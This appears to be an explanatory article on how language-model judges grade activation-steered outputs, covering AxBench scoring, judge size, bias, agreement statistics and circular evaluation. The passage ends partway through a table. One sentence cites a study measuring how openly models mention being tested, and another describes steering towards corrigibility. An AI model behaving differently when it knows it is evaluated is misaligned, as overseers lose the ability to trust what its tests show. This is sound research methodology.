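# Using stronger judge models to grade steered language-model outputs

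## How are steered outputs graded?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces and passes to the next. Adding a suitable list of fixed numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations at one layer can push the output towards a topic, a tone or a habit such as refusing requests. The steering strength is the number that multiplies the vector, and the resulting text is the steered output.

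Checking whether steering worked requires reading the model's outputs. Researchers produce far more text than they can read, so they usually have a second language model, the judge, score or compare the outputs using written instructions (a rubric). Many judges are small, cheap models. Some also supplied the examples used to create the steering, or come from the same family as the model under test. The natural remedy is a stronger judge, meaning one that grades more accurately, which is usually but not always a larger or newer model. But a judge can be accurate without being independent of the steering method or the model under test, and vice versa.

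### From a vector to a text

Take the concept "response contains emojis". Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, included it among 150 concepts towards which they steered three small open models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. For each concept they generated 50 texts that show it and 50 that lack it, ran the model over both sets and recorded the activations at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other leaves the steering vector:

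v = (average activation over texts with the concept) − (average activation over texts without it)

At each step of generation, the researchers add αv to the model's activations at that layer, where α is the steering strength. Their example uses the prompt "What is machine learning?" If α is too low, the model replies with a plain sentence calling machine learning a subset of artificial intelligence. With a better α, it gives the same sentence with emojis. If α is too high, the output is little more than a row of emojis.

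Fan and colleagues generated 1.42 million texts this way. As the strength increases, the success rate rises and then falls, and across the full range of strengths no pairing of model and vector method succeeded in more than about 23% of attempts. The useful range also depends on the vector method. On two of the three models, vectors taken from a linear classifier needed roughly 20 times the strength of vectors made by subtracting averages. The value of α therefore doesn't show whether the steering worked.

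A few lines of code can check whether a reply contains emojis, but they would also pass a reply that is nothing but emojis. Code would be no use for another concept on the same list, a reply in the persona of a caring peer. Researchers do use code when a concept produces specific text that can be searched for. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, steered Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, towards particular temperatures and searched the output for the target term, alongside a language-model judge. Code can also search for refusals, since models tend to refuse in stock phrases, but its count may differ from a judge's. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a search for phrases such as "I must decline" found refusals in 34.4% of replies to harmless requests, while the judge found them in 46.3%. The search misses refusals that don't use the listed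 phrases, and the judge may count replies that are not refusals, so the two percentages don't show which method is more accurate.

Human readers could settle it, for a sample. Fan and colleagues had three people check 600 of their texts, about one in 2,400.

### The pipeline, and where other models enter it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set a pattern that much of the later work follows. It compares steering methods with plain prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model.

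The concept names come from a public catalogue of features in Gemma models. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate directions, found these features. Another model, either GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini, wrote most of the names before the work started.

The next step is to write contrasting examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that work the concept in, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. GPT-4o-mini is a weak teacher here, meaning a small model that supplies the examples, labels or scores a steering pipeline relies on. The steering vector will reflect GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of the concept. GPT-4o-mini was also told to relate each response to the concept even if that made the response somewhat less coherent, so the vector may also pick up a little of that awkwardness. Cowley and colleagues used gemini-3.5-flash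 for the same job and checked ten continuations from each pool of prompts by hand.

Researchers extract the vector either by arithmetic, as with the emojis, or by ordinary training. Wu and colleagues tried several methods, including training vectors directly to make the positive examples more likely. This step uses no outside model, but every flaw in the examples passes into the vector.

The next step is to choose the layer and strength. Wu and colleagues fixed the layers in advance but used the judge to choose the strength before the final grading. For each concept, they tried 14 strength factors between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one with the best judge scores on a separate half of the test instructions.

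The steered model responded to ten everyday instructions per concept, taken from a standard set called AlpacaEval, in at most 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the last step, Wu and colleagues graded the responses with GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the examples.

### The AxBench scoring rule

The judge receives each text once for each of three rubrics. Each time, it returns a short explanation and then a score of 0, 1 or 2.

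- C, the concept score, is for how fully the concept appears. The judge receives the concept and the text, with orders to disregard grammar and logical coherence.
- I, the instruction score, is for whether the text is on the topic of the instruction. Grammar, coherence and informativeness do not count.
- F, the fluency score, is for how well the text reads. The judge receives the text alone, and 0 is for writing that is incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 for noticeable errors, 2 for near-perfect prose.

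When Wu and colleagues tried to grade everything with a single prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a person. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same separation to human raters, who rate the fluency of the response alone, then see the instruction, then the concept, and cannot change earlier ratings.

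The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Written out, as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a later paper that borrows the rule, it is:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with S = 0 if any of the three is 0

S runs from 0 to 2. The fraction is undefined when a score is 0, but it approaches 0 as any one of the scores does, so S is taken to be 0 in that case. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which combines two scores in the same way, states this rule explicitly. A text with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets an S of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

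*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that steering directions reached a mean concept score of 0.78 over ten concepts when steering strength was chosen to maximize that score. But their best combined score averaged only 0.20, because the strengths that brought out niche concepts also began to damage fluency and instruction-following.

Wu and colleagues print several graded texts for one concept, "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", all in response to a request to explain natural selection. At a strength factor of 0.2, one of their trained vectors barely changed the explanation, which compares natural selection to children in a playground. The judge gave it C = 0, I = 2 and F = 1, so S = 0. The fluency score is harsh, since the passage reads smoothly until the token limit cuts it off. At a factor of 1.0, the same method produced a description of lively birds in a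 meadow at sunset that said little about evolution. It scored C = 1, I = 1 and F = 2, so S = 1.2. A vector from another method reduced the text to stray function words and punctuation, with an occasional "happy", and scored C = 1, I = 0 and F = 0, so S = 0. Prompting without a steering vector produced a warm but proper account of beak shapes, which scored C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, so S = 1.5.

Now suppose that a vector is too strong and the output goes round in circles, cheerful phrases over and over with an occasional mention of species. A careful human grader gives C = 2, I = 1 and F = 0, so S = 0. A judge that is a little lenient on fluency gives F = 1 instead, and then:

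S = 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 3 / 2.5 = 1.2

A one-point error on a single rubric has given a broken text the same score as the readable meadow text. That score is inflated, meaning it is higher than careful human graders would give under the same rubric. A one-point error further up the scale has a much smaller effect. With C = 2 and I = 1 as before, raising F from 1 to 2 moves S only from 1.2 to 1.5. Confusing a 0 with a 1 distorts the score most, and over-steered text tends to fall near that border.

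The average scores that such errors can affect are low. In the AxBench results, vectors made by subtracting averages scored 0.239 overall, the best steering-vector method scored 0.543, and prompting scored 0.894. If the judge misgraded one text in ten in the way just described, a method's average would rise by 0.12, which is half the subtraction vectors' score.

The concept score doesn't penalize incoherence, because the judge is told in the rubric to ignore it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), whose rating scales differ from AxBench's, gives an example using corrigibility, here a model's readiness to accept changes to itself. Gemma-2-9B-IT replied fluently at strength 2 but got stuck repeating one question at strength 10, and the judge still counted the repetitive reply as corrigible. The paper therefore filters on a separate fluency score, so excluding such replies depends on that score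 being accurate.

### Which judges researchers use

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for side effects, keeps AxBench's three scores. So does *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which builds a control channel into a model during pretraining. Other papers change the scoring to suit their task. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) drops the instruction score because its model continues an opening passage, and the judge rates only the concept and the quality of the continuation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 to measure how openly a model mentions that it is being tested. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the judge gives two yes-or-no labels, one for the target behaviour and one for readable text. In *Forecasting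 Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the judge rates every text on 67 behaviours.

The table sets these beside two papers from earlier in the section. It illustrates practice in 2026 and is not a survey.

| Paper | Judge | Steered models | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | GPT-4o-mini | — | C, I and F, each 0–2 |
| Castillo and colleagues | gpt-5.6-luna | Mancelle-400M and 3B, Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM3-3B | C, I and F, each 0–2 |
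| Cowley and colleagues | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Gemma-2-2B | scores under adapted AxBench rubrics |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B | under-steered, successful or over-steered |
| Heidari and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B and 32B, Olmo3-7B and 32B | one score, 0–3 |
| Madsen and colleagues | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Steerling-8B | concept and quality, each 0–2 |
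| *Where Steering Signals Come From* | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | two yes-or-no labels |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B among others, the largest about 12B | ratings on 67 behaviours |

Every judge whose size is public is larger than the models it grades, but the margin varies. Mistral-Small has three times as many parameters as Steerling-8B, while Qwen2.5-14B has only about 1.5 times as many as Gemma-2-9B. Three of the five closed judges have "mini", "nano" or "lite" in their names, labels that makers give to their cheaper models.

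A larger judge can still come from the same family as the model it grades. Qwen2.5-14B is twice as large as Qwen2.5-7B, but both are Qwen2.5 models. Gemma-4-31B grades models from an earlier generation of its own family. Castillo and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to their own model, Mancelle-3B. But they had also used GPT-5.6 Luna to decide which features were good enough for Mancelle-3B's control channel, so its judgments had already influenced how the model was built.

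### Reliability, validity and agreement

A judge is reliable if it gives the same text the same score each time, and valid if the score measures what it is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, it might always give the circling text F = 1, which is the wrong score.

Grading repeatedly or reducing the randomness in the judge's responses improves only reliability. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1.0, so its responses vary somewhat by chance. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has GPT-4o grade at temperature 0 and averages two passes. It also partly addresses validity by giving the judge an unsteered text, a steered one and one steered with a random vector of the same size, shuffled and unlabelled, so the judge cannot favour the steered text because of its label. The rubric can also make grades invalid. AxBench's instruction score measures only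 whether a text is on topic, so a judge that made no mistakes could give full marks to a fluent, cheerful account of natural selection that gets the biology wrong.

Researchers test a judge's validity by comparing its scores with people's. The usual measure is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that five people each rated 30 steered texts for AxBench. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but only moderately in both cases.

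Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares only the order of the scores, so it suits comparisons between two steering methods, where order matters more than the exact numbers. It does not detect uniform inflation. A judge that scores every text half a point higher than humans do still has a rank correlation of 1 with the human scores. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between Gemma-4-31B and a second judge from the Qwen family on the texts that both scored. It bases its main claims on this rank agreement, not on the absolute scores.

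For labels such as "refused" or "over-steered", the common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Genesis Steering* shows why correcting for chance matters. Its judge, Gemma-2-27B, agreed with a separate classifier for harmful text on 94.9% of 45,200 replies to harmful requests. But most of those replies were refusals. The judge marked only 10.0% of them as compliance and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful, and two graders assigning labels at random at those rates would agree about 81% of the time. The actual agreement was about 14 points higher, out of a possible 19, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.74. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between GPT-5-nano's labels and those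 of their human annotators.

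## What goes wrong when a small model grades?

When a judge compares two steering methods, the number of grading errors matters less than how they are split between the methods. A judge can misgrade a large share of texts and still rank the methods correctly, while a few errors can reverse the ranking if they all fall on one method's output.

Small judges can go wrong in at least four ways. A judge may score everything too high by about the same amount. It may bunch its scores, for instance by giving nearly every text a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. It may fail to follow the rubric, either by grading something outside it or by returning no usable score. Or it may give higher scores for surface cues that often accompany a quality, such as the concept's keywords or a confident tone, even where the quality itself is missing.

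### Which errors distort a comparison

Researchers usually want a difference from the judge: how much more of the concept appears with steering than without it. Take the judge's error on a text to be its score minus the score that careful human graders would give. Then, on average over many texts:

measured gain = true gain + (average judge error on steered text − average judge error on unsteered text)

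An error of the same size on both sides cancels. An error that occurs only on steered text goes into the result in full. Suppose careful graders would give the unsteered replies an average concept score of 0.2 and the steered replies 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 2. These invented judges then report:

| Grader | Unsteered | Steered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Judge that adds 0.3 to every score | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
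| Judge that pulls every score halfway towards 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Judge that ignores the rubric and picks 0, 1 or 2 at random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judge that adds 0.3 for piled-up keywords, found only in steered text | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The judge with the constant offset and the judge that rewards keywords both give the steered replies 1.1 and differ only in their scores for the unsteered replies. The keyword judge overstates the gain by half, while the constant offset leaves the gain unchanged. Bunching and random scoring hide a real effect, which can lead a researcher to drop a method that works, but they don't create a false one.

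The same formula applies when comparing two steering methods, with the second method's output in place of the unsteered text. Suppose careful graders would give method A an average score of 0.9 and method B 0.8, and that 5% of A's texts are broken, compared with 40% of B's. A judge that scores each broken text half a point too high would give A an average of 0.925 and B 1.0, ranking the worse method first.

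Even a constant offset generally doesn't cancel when scores are combined nonlinearly, as in AxBench's harmonic mean. Suppose an unsteered reply is fluent and on topic but lacks the concept (C = 0, I = 2, F = 2, so S = 0), and a steered reply shows it partly (C = 1, I = 2, F = 2, so S = 1.5). If the judge adds one point to both concept scores, the combined scores become 1.5 and 2, and a true gain of 1.5 shrinks to 0.5. Offsets also stop being constant near the top of a scale, because the judge can't score above the maximum. And they don't cancel in a claim about a single number, such as "the vector succeeds in 60% of replies".

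For yes-or-no labels the algebra is slightly different. Let m be the share of true cases that the judge misses and f the share of false cases that it wrongly accepts. If both rates are the same on steered and unsteered text, then:

measured gain = (1 − m − f) × true gain

Suppose a judge misses 10% of true cases and accepts 10% of false ones. A true rise from 5% to 35% of replies then looks like a rise of 24 points instead of 30. So a judge that is equally inaccurate on steered and unsteered text makes steering look weaker than it is. To inflate the gain, the judge has to accept false cases at a higher rate in steered text than in unsteered text. If it accepts 30% of false cases in steered text and 10% in unsteered text, the same rise looks like 37 points. Overall accuracy on a benchmark doesn't distinguish these two situations, so it is a poor guide to whether a small judge's steering scores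 are inflated.

### Keywords and broken text

There is a good reason to expect extra false positives on steered text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as the strength grows, the steering vector swamps everything else in the model's activations. In the limit the probabilities of the next token depend only on the vector's direction, and the prompt has no influence left. When they steered real models at a strength of 200, the likeliest next tokens for "evil" included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly", and those for "joy" included "ecstatic" and "laughter". Over-steered text therefore tends to fill up with the concept's vocabulary just as it stops making sense. (Sometimes a punctuation mark becomes the likeliest token, and the text breaks down without the keywords.)

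To measure how often a concept appeared, the three researchers sampled 32 completions for 12 prompts at each strength and had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, label each completion 1 or 0. They instructed the judge to count any word linked to the concept as enough for a 1, even in text that made no sense. The judge is therefore correct to give a 1 to a string of unconnected keywords. The resulting curves show how often related words appear, which is what the theory is about, rather than rates of evil or joyful behaviour.

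The judge still misapplied its own rubric. The theory predicts an S-shaped curve, with the concept becoming steadily more common as steering strength rises. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B, a model one-twelfth the judge's size, towards "evil", the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. They read the outputs and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt removed most of these false positives. It included examples of sorrowful or gloomy word lists that should score 0, and reserved a score of 1 for outputs whose dominant meaning was malicious harm or cruelty. The researchers also doubt that finer scores would have helped much on their own, because the same judge might still give "sad" some credit for evil.

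They then checked whether the choice of judge mattered. Four models labelled the outputs of two steered models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B, each steered at two layers:

- Qwen3-0.6B-Base
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
- Mistral-7B-Instruct
- Gemma-3-12B-IT

The three larger judges, all trained to follow instructions, consistently produced similar S-shaped curves. Qwen3-0.6B-Base produced unreliable ones.

The judge that failed is both the smallest and the only base model, meaning it has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Its failure therefore doesn't establish a minimum size for judges. Testing an instruction-tuned model of 0.6 billion parameters would separate the effects of size and training, but the comparison doesn't include one. The judge also may not have inflated its scores. The scale of one of the plots suggests that they stayed close to zero at every steering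 strength, as they would if the model wasn't answering the question.

The agreement among the other three judges is somewhat encouraging for small judges. Two of them have 7 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the Qwen3-8B they graded, and they produced much the same curve as the 12-billion-parameter judge. But the comparison covers only the shapes of the curves, with no agreement figures or human labels. All the judges also used the same permissive prompt, so they could have agreed while making the same mistake, such as counting "sad" as evil.

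The repetitive reply in *Sweep Less, Steer More* shows that a broken text can still score high for corrigibility. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded AxBench, and it scored corrigibility from −5 (refuses correction) to +5 (welcomes it). The user had proposed a change to the model's conversational style, and the model said it was ready to try it before it began to repeat itself. The judge gave this reply 0 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility. The fluent reply at the lower steering strength scored only two points higher for corrigibility.

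The paper rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, so +3 becomes 0.8. Unsteered replies from the same model averaged 0.59. A vector that turned every reply into a loop of this kind would appear to raise corrigibility by 0.21.

It's less clear that GPT-4o-mini made a mistake. The rubric measures only how willing the answer is to accept correction, and the reply begins by accepting it. A careful human with the same instructions might also have given a positive score. The paper's fluency filter, which is separate from the behaviour rubric, keeps a pairing of layer and strength only if more than 28 of its 32 replies score at least 1. The researchers read a selection of scores and found GPT-4o-mini reliable for the purpose, though they didn't systematically compare it with other judges. One example shows that the error can happen, but not how often.

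### When the judge returns no usable score

A judge may also break the required format, and the software then has to replace the missing score. *Sweep Less, Steer More* records a 0 after three failed attempts to read a score. On the corrigibility scale, 0 is the neutral midpoint, but on the hallucination scale, which runs from 0 to 5, it means a fully accurate answer. The same failure can therefore raise one behaviour's average and lower another's. If steered text causes more of these failures than ordinary text, the zeros no longer cancel out when the two are compared.

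Format failures are now rare except in the smallest models. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Every model of 3 billion parameters or more that could answer directly gave a readable verdict at least 99.7% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B did so 94% of the time when limited to ten tokens. But under that limit, its choice between "correct" and "incorrect" was right only 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss. When it could reason first, its accuracy rose to 66%.

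### What improves as the judge grows

The effect of size is clearest when the judges come from the same model family. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used four Qwen3 models as judges, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested them on four datasets that have known labels but no answers from steered models. On three of the datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. On the fourth, it grades a single answer on a three-level scale.

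| Dataset | Task | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | pick the better answer, from deliberately difficult pairs | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | pick the answer that people preferred | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | pick the better answer, on a broad range of topics | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | grade one technical answer on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

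The smallest model does no better than chance on LLMBar, and most of the improvement comes by 4 billion parameters, where the model reaches 61.7%. The step from 1.7 to 4 billion is the only one between neighbouring sizes that is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Increasing model size brings no benefit on PandaLM.

The apparent fall on Judge's Verdict could be chance, since there are only 200 examples and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Still, its format is the closest of the four to grading steered text, with one text at a time and a short scale, and its results show no sign that a Qwen3 judge nearly 19 times as large grades better. The labels are also noisy, with a kappa of only 0.56 between humans. The best judge in the study reached 0.62.

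Susceptibility to irrelevant features changed more. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and found that Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time. The larger commercial models in the study, successive releases of MiniMax-M2, did so 12% to 15% of the time. They also padded answers with a fixed, harmless string of text. The resulting bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Across all eight judges in the main comparison, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.96 with the rate of order-dependent verdicts. This correlation is strong, but it comes from one dataset and two model families.

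AxBench's judge scores one text at a time, so order effects don't arise. Padding is more relevant, because a text that loops until it reaches the token limit is padded with repetition.

Asking the small judge several times and taking the majority answer does little to correct these errors. When Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting helps when the answers contain different mistakes, but the Qwen3 judges mostly repeated the same ones, with an error correlation of at least 0.94 between samples.

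The second study of judge size focuses on surface cues. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For style cues, a Gemini model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained a superficial feature, such as a more assertive tone, extra length or neater formatting, and the better one lost it. A stronger Gemini model then removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs and found that the original ranking still held in 97.

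The main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, looks only at pairs the judge got right before the change:

bias sensitivity rate = (pairs right before the change and wrong after it) / (pairs right before the change)

Comparing a judge's verdicts before and after a cue is added separates susceptibility to the cue from ignorance. A judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 has made an ordinary error. It shows bias if it first picks the right answer, then switches when the wrong one is reworded to sound more confident.

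Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of size using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate, both with and without the cues. In judges that write out their verdicts, the kind researchers normally use for steering, the bias sensitivity rate fell noticeably with size. In judges trained to output only a number, it stayed low at every size. But the researchers had already trained all of these models against bias, so the trend may not hold for small models without that training.

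Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 71.8% of the original pairs and had a bias sensitivity rate of 26.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger commercial model from Anthropic, was right on 83.9% and had a rate of 10.2%. The gap was widest for length, where the rates were 36% for Qwen and 11% for Claude. Neater formatting changed Qwen's verdicts in 42% of cases and Claude's in 22%.

Some of these changes are noise, since an inconsistent judge will also switch from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-7B switched from right to wrong 886 times and from wrong to right 416 times across 4,504 pairs, a net loss of 470. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of 93. Net loss is the better guide to how a judge will affect a comparison between steering methods, because it measures a consistent shift in one direction. Qwen's net loss is about five times Claude's, a wider gap than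 in the headline rates.

Training against bias closed most of the gap without any increase in model size. Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity rate fell to 10.8%, close to Claude's, while its accuracy on the original pairs barely changed, at 72.1%. Its training used the same kinds of cue as the test, so the test probably overstates its resistance to bias. Even so, the result shows that a judge can become much harder to mislead without becoming much better at telling good answers from bad. The 12 cues in JudgeBiasBench do not include piled-up keywords, the cue most typical of steered text, so the test does not measure either model's resistance to them.

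### The case for small judges

Laddha and colleagues offer the best evidence that small models can grade well. Two models, one strong and one weaker, answered questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge then received the question, the reference answer and one of these solutions, and had to say whether the solution was correct. A program had already settled the right verdict by comparing the final answers. Every judge made 64,824 such decisions in each setting, once with only ten tokens for the verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning first. (Models that always reason did only the longer version.)

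The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the program 89.6% of the time. Qwen3-14B agreed 89.5% of the time, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) 88.2%, and Qwen3-4B 87.8%, so both small models were within two points of the best. None of them was specially trained to judge. Laddha and colleagues also gave the top judges six system prompts meant to sway them, including a strict persona and a lenient one, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%.

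Results are more mixed below about 3 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B scored 86.0%, but Qwen3-0.6B reached only 76.4% and Llama-3.2-1B 65.5%, each in its better setting. Together with the Qwen3 results on LLMBar, these scores suggest that the smallest judges are the risky ones and that returns diminish quickly above 4 billion parameters, at least for tasks like these.

The figure near 90% should be compared with a baseline. GSM8K, one of the eight benchmarks, is a set of school mathematics problems. The two solvers answered 95.5% and 82.5% of them correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would score about 89%. The top judges did better on mathematics, at 92 to 97%, and the baseline is presumably lower on harder benchmarks. But high accuracy on mostly correct answers doesn't show that a judge catches the wrong ones, and a judge of steered output has to catch bad texts.

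Grading mathematics is also a different task from grading steered replies. A judge that has the reference answer mainly has to find the solution's final number and check whether it matches, but there is no reference answer for how far a reply takes on the persona of a caring peer. The solutions were also ordinary model output, with no steering to push them into loops. Even with the reference answer, the top judges fell to between 76 and 80% on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

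SLMJury also includes a test closer to grading steered text. The judges rated the overall quality of 80 conversations from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended dialogues, on a scale from 1 to 5. Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, dropped to ninth place, with a rank correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same size trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. The reference scores came from two much larger models, not from people, so a small judge with a low correlation disagreed with those models but wasn't necessarily wrong. Still, the change in order suggests that a judge good at checking answers may not be good at rating quality.

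Whether reasoning before the verdict helped also depended on the task. Of the 13 judges that could grade with or without reasoning, 8 were more accurate on mathematics with ten-token verdicts, and 8 were more accurate on general reasoning when they reasoned first. Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, when it could reason before answering. That gain was far larger than the overall benchmark gain from increasing model size from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

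Some checks on steered text resemble SLMJury's tasks. Whether a reply refuses a request, contains emojis or names a particular temperature has a definite answer, and a small instruction-tuned model may well handle such checks. The three labels that Fan and colleagues used (under-steered, successful, over-steered) are harder to assign because the judge must detect broken text, but GPT-5-nano's labels closely matched those of human annotators. Corrigibility scores from −5 to 5 and AxBench's three scores are much further from what SLMJury's correctness tests measure, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with people only moderately on the AxBench scores.

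## When is a score circular, and does capability cure it?

An accurate judge can still be unsuitable for a particular experiment if it has some connection to the outputs it scores. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples used to derive the steering vectors, then graded the steered outputs. If it has an unusual interpretation of a concept, the vectors will reflect that interpretation, and outputs that express it will get high grades.

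A score is circular when it depends on the same model, data or signal that shaped the output being scored. In steering research, this can happen in several ways:

- The steered model grades its own output, sometimes with the steering vector still active.
- A relative of the steered model grades it, such as a larger model from the same family.
- The judge also wrote the training examples or the concept descriptions, a problem sometimes called preference leakage.
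- The judge's scores chose the steering strength or trained the intervention.

A circular score can still be accurate. A model that wrote the examples for "response contains emojis" can spot an emoji as well as any other model. But when the score is circular, a high score alone can't show whether the vector worked or the output matches assumptions that the judge put into the pipeline.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in search-engine research and gives an extreme case. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the result. The circularity is harder to see when a language model replaces BM25. It can also arise by accident, through shared training data or methods,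 even when the system's builders and evaluators work separately.

### The same judge with and without a loop

Dietz and colleagues ran an experiment that changes a judge's dependence while leaving its capability alone. The judge was Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. They took the 60 best of 75 search systems submitted to a public competition in 2024, for which human relevance labels also existed, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. When there are no ties:

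τ = 1 − 2 × (share of system pairs that the two graders put in opposite order)

Umbrela and the human labels disagreed on the order of about 8% of system pairs, which gives a τ of 0.84. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored the systems again. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and τ fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, where researchers most need a reliable ranking, τ was 0.44.

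The scores also became inflated. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and rewards lists that put relevant documents near the top. Twelve re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The high scores with Umbrela's labels are almost inevitable, because a list sorted by Umbrela's grades is already in the best order under those grades and can lose points only for missing relevant documents.

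Umbrela is a decent judge. Re-sorting by its grades improved the systems according to the human labels too, so it was worth building into them. Its grades also agreed well with human grades when few of the systems used a language-model grader internally. One system that did was already an outlier before the re-sorting, scoring 0.81 from Umbrela and 0.63 from people.

Some of the fall in τ may instead come from sorting 60 systems by the same grades, which makes them more alike and so harder for any judge to rank. Scoring the re-sorted lists with an unrelated judge would show how much this matters, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison. Greater similarity wouldn't explain why Umbrela's scores are so far above the human ones, though.

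### What GPT-4o-mini touched in AxBench

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Wu and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, the version listed in an appendix, both to generate the data and to grade the outputs. They also used its scores to set the steering strengths, and either it or GPT-3.5-turbo had named most of the concepts. However, it isn't related to the steered Gemma models.

The judge's habits can reach the outputs through the examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote only the responses that contain the concept, so subtracting one average from the other captures both the concept and anything else that distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's. Adding the resulting vector may make the output sound slightly more like GPT-4o-mini, and a judge that favors its own style would then give a higher score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

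Some evidence suggests that the examples contain such traces. Wu and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier that only counts words could tell texts with a concept from texts without it. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, was 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers say that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. But much of its success must come from the concept's own vocabulary, and the test set also included misleading near-misses written by GPT-4o-mini, so the figure doesn't measure style alone.

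GPT-4o-mini didn't classify its own examples perfectly either. When the researchers had it rate to what extent the concept was present in the same texts, its AUROC was 0.929, slightly below the subtraction vectors' 0.942.

If circularity explained most of the AxBench steering results, the methods that rely most on GPT-4o-mini's examples should score highest. The table gives the average overall scores of seven methods.

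| Method | Use of GPT-4o-mini's examples | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
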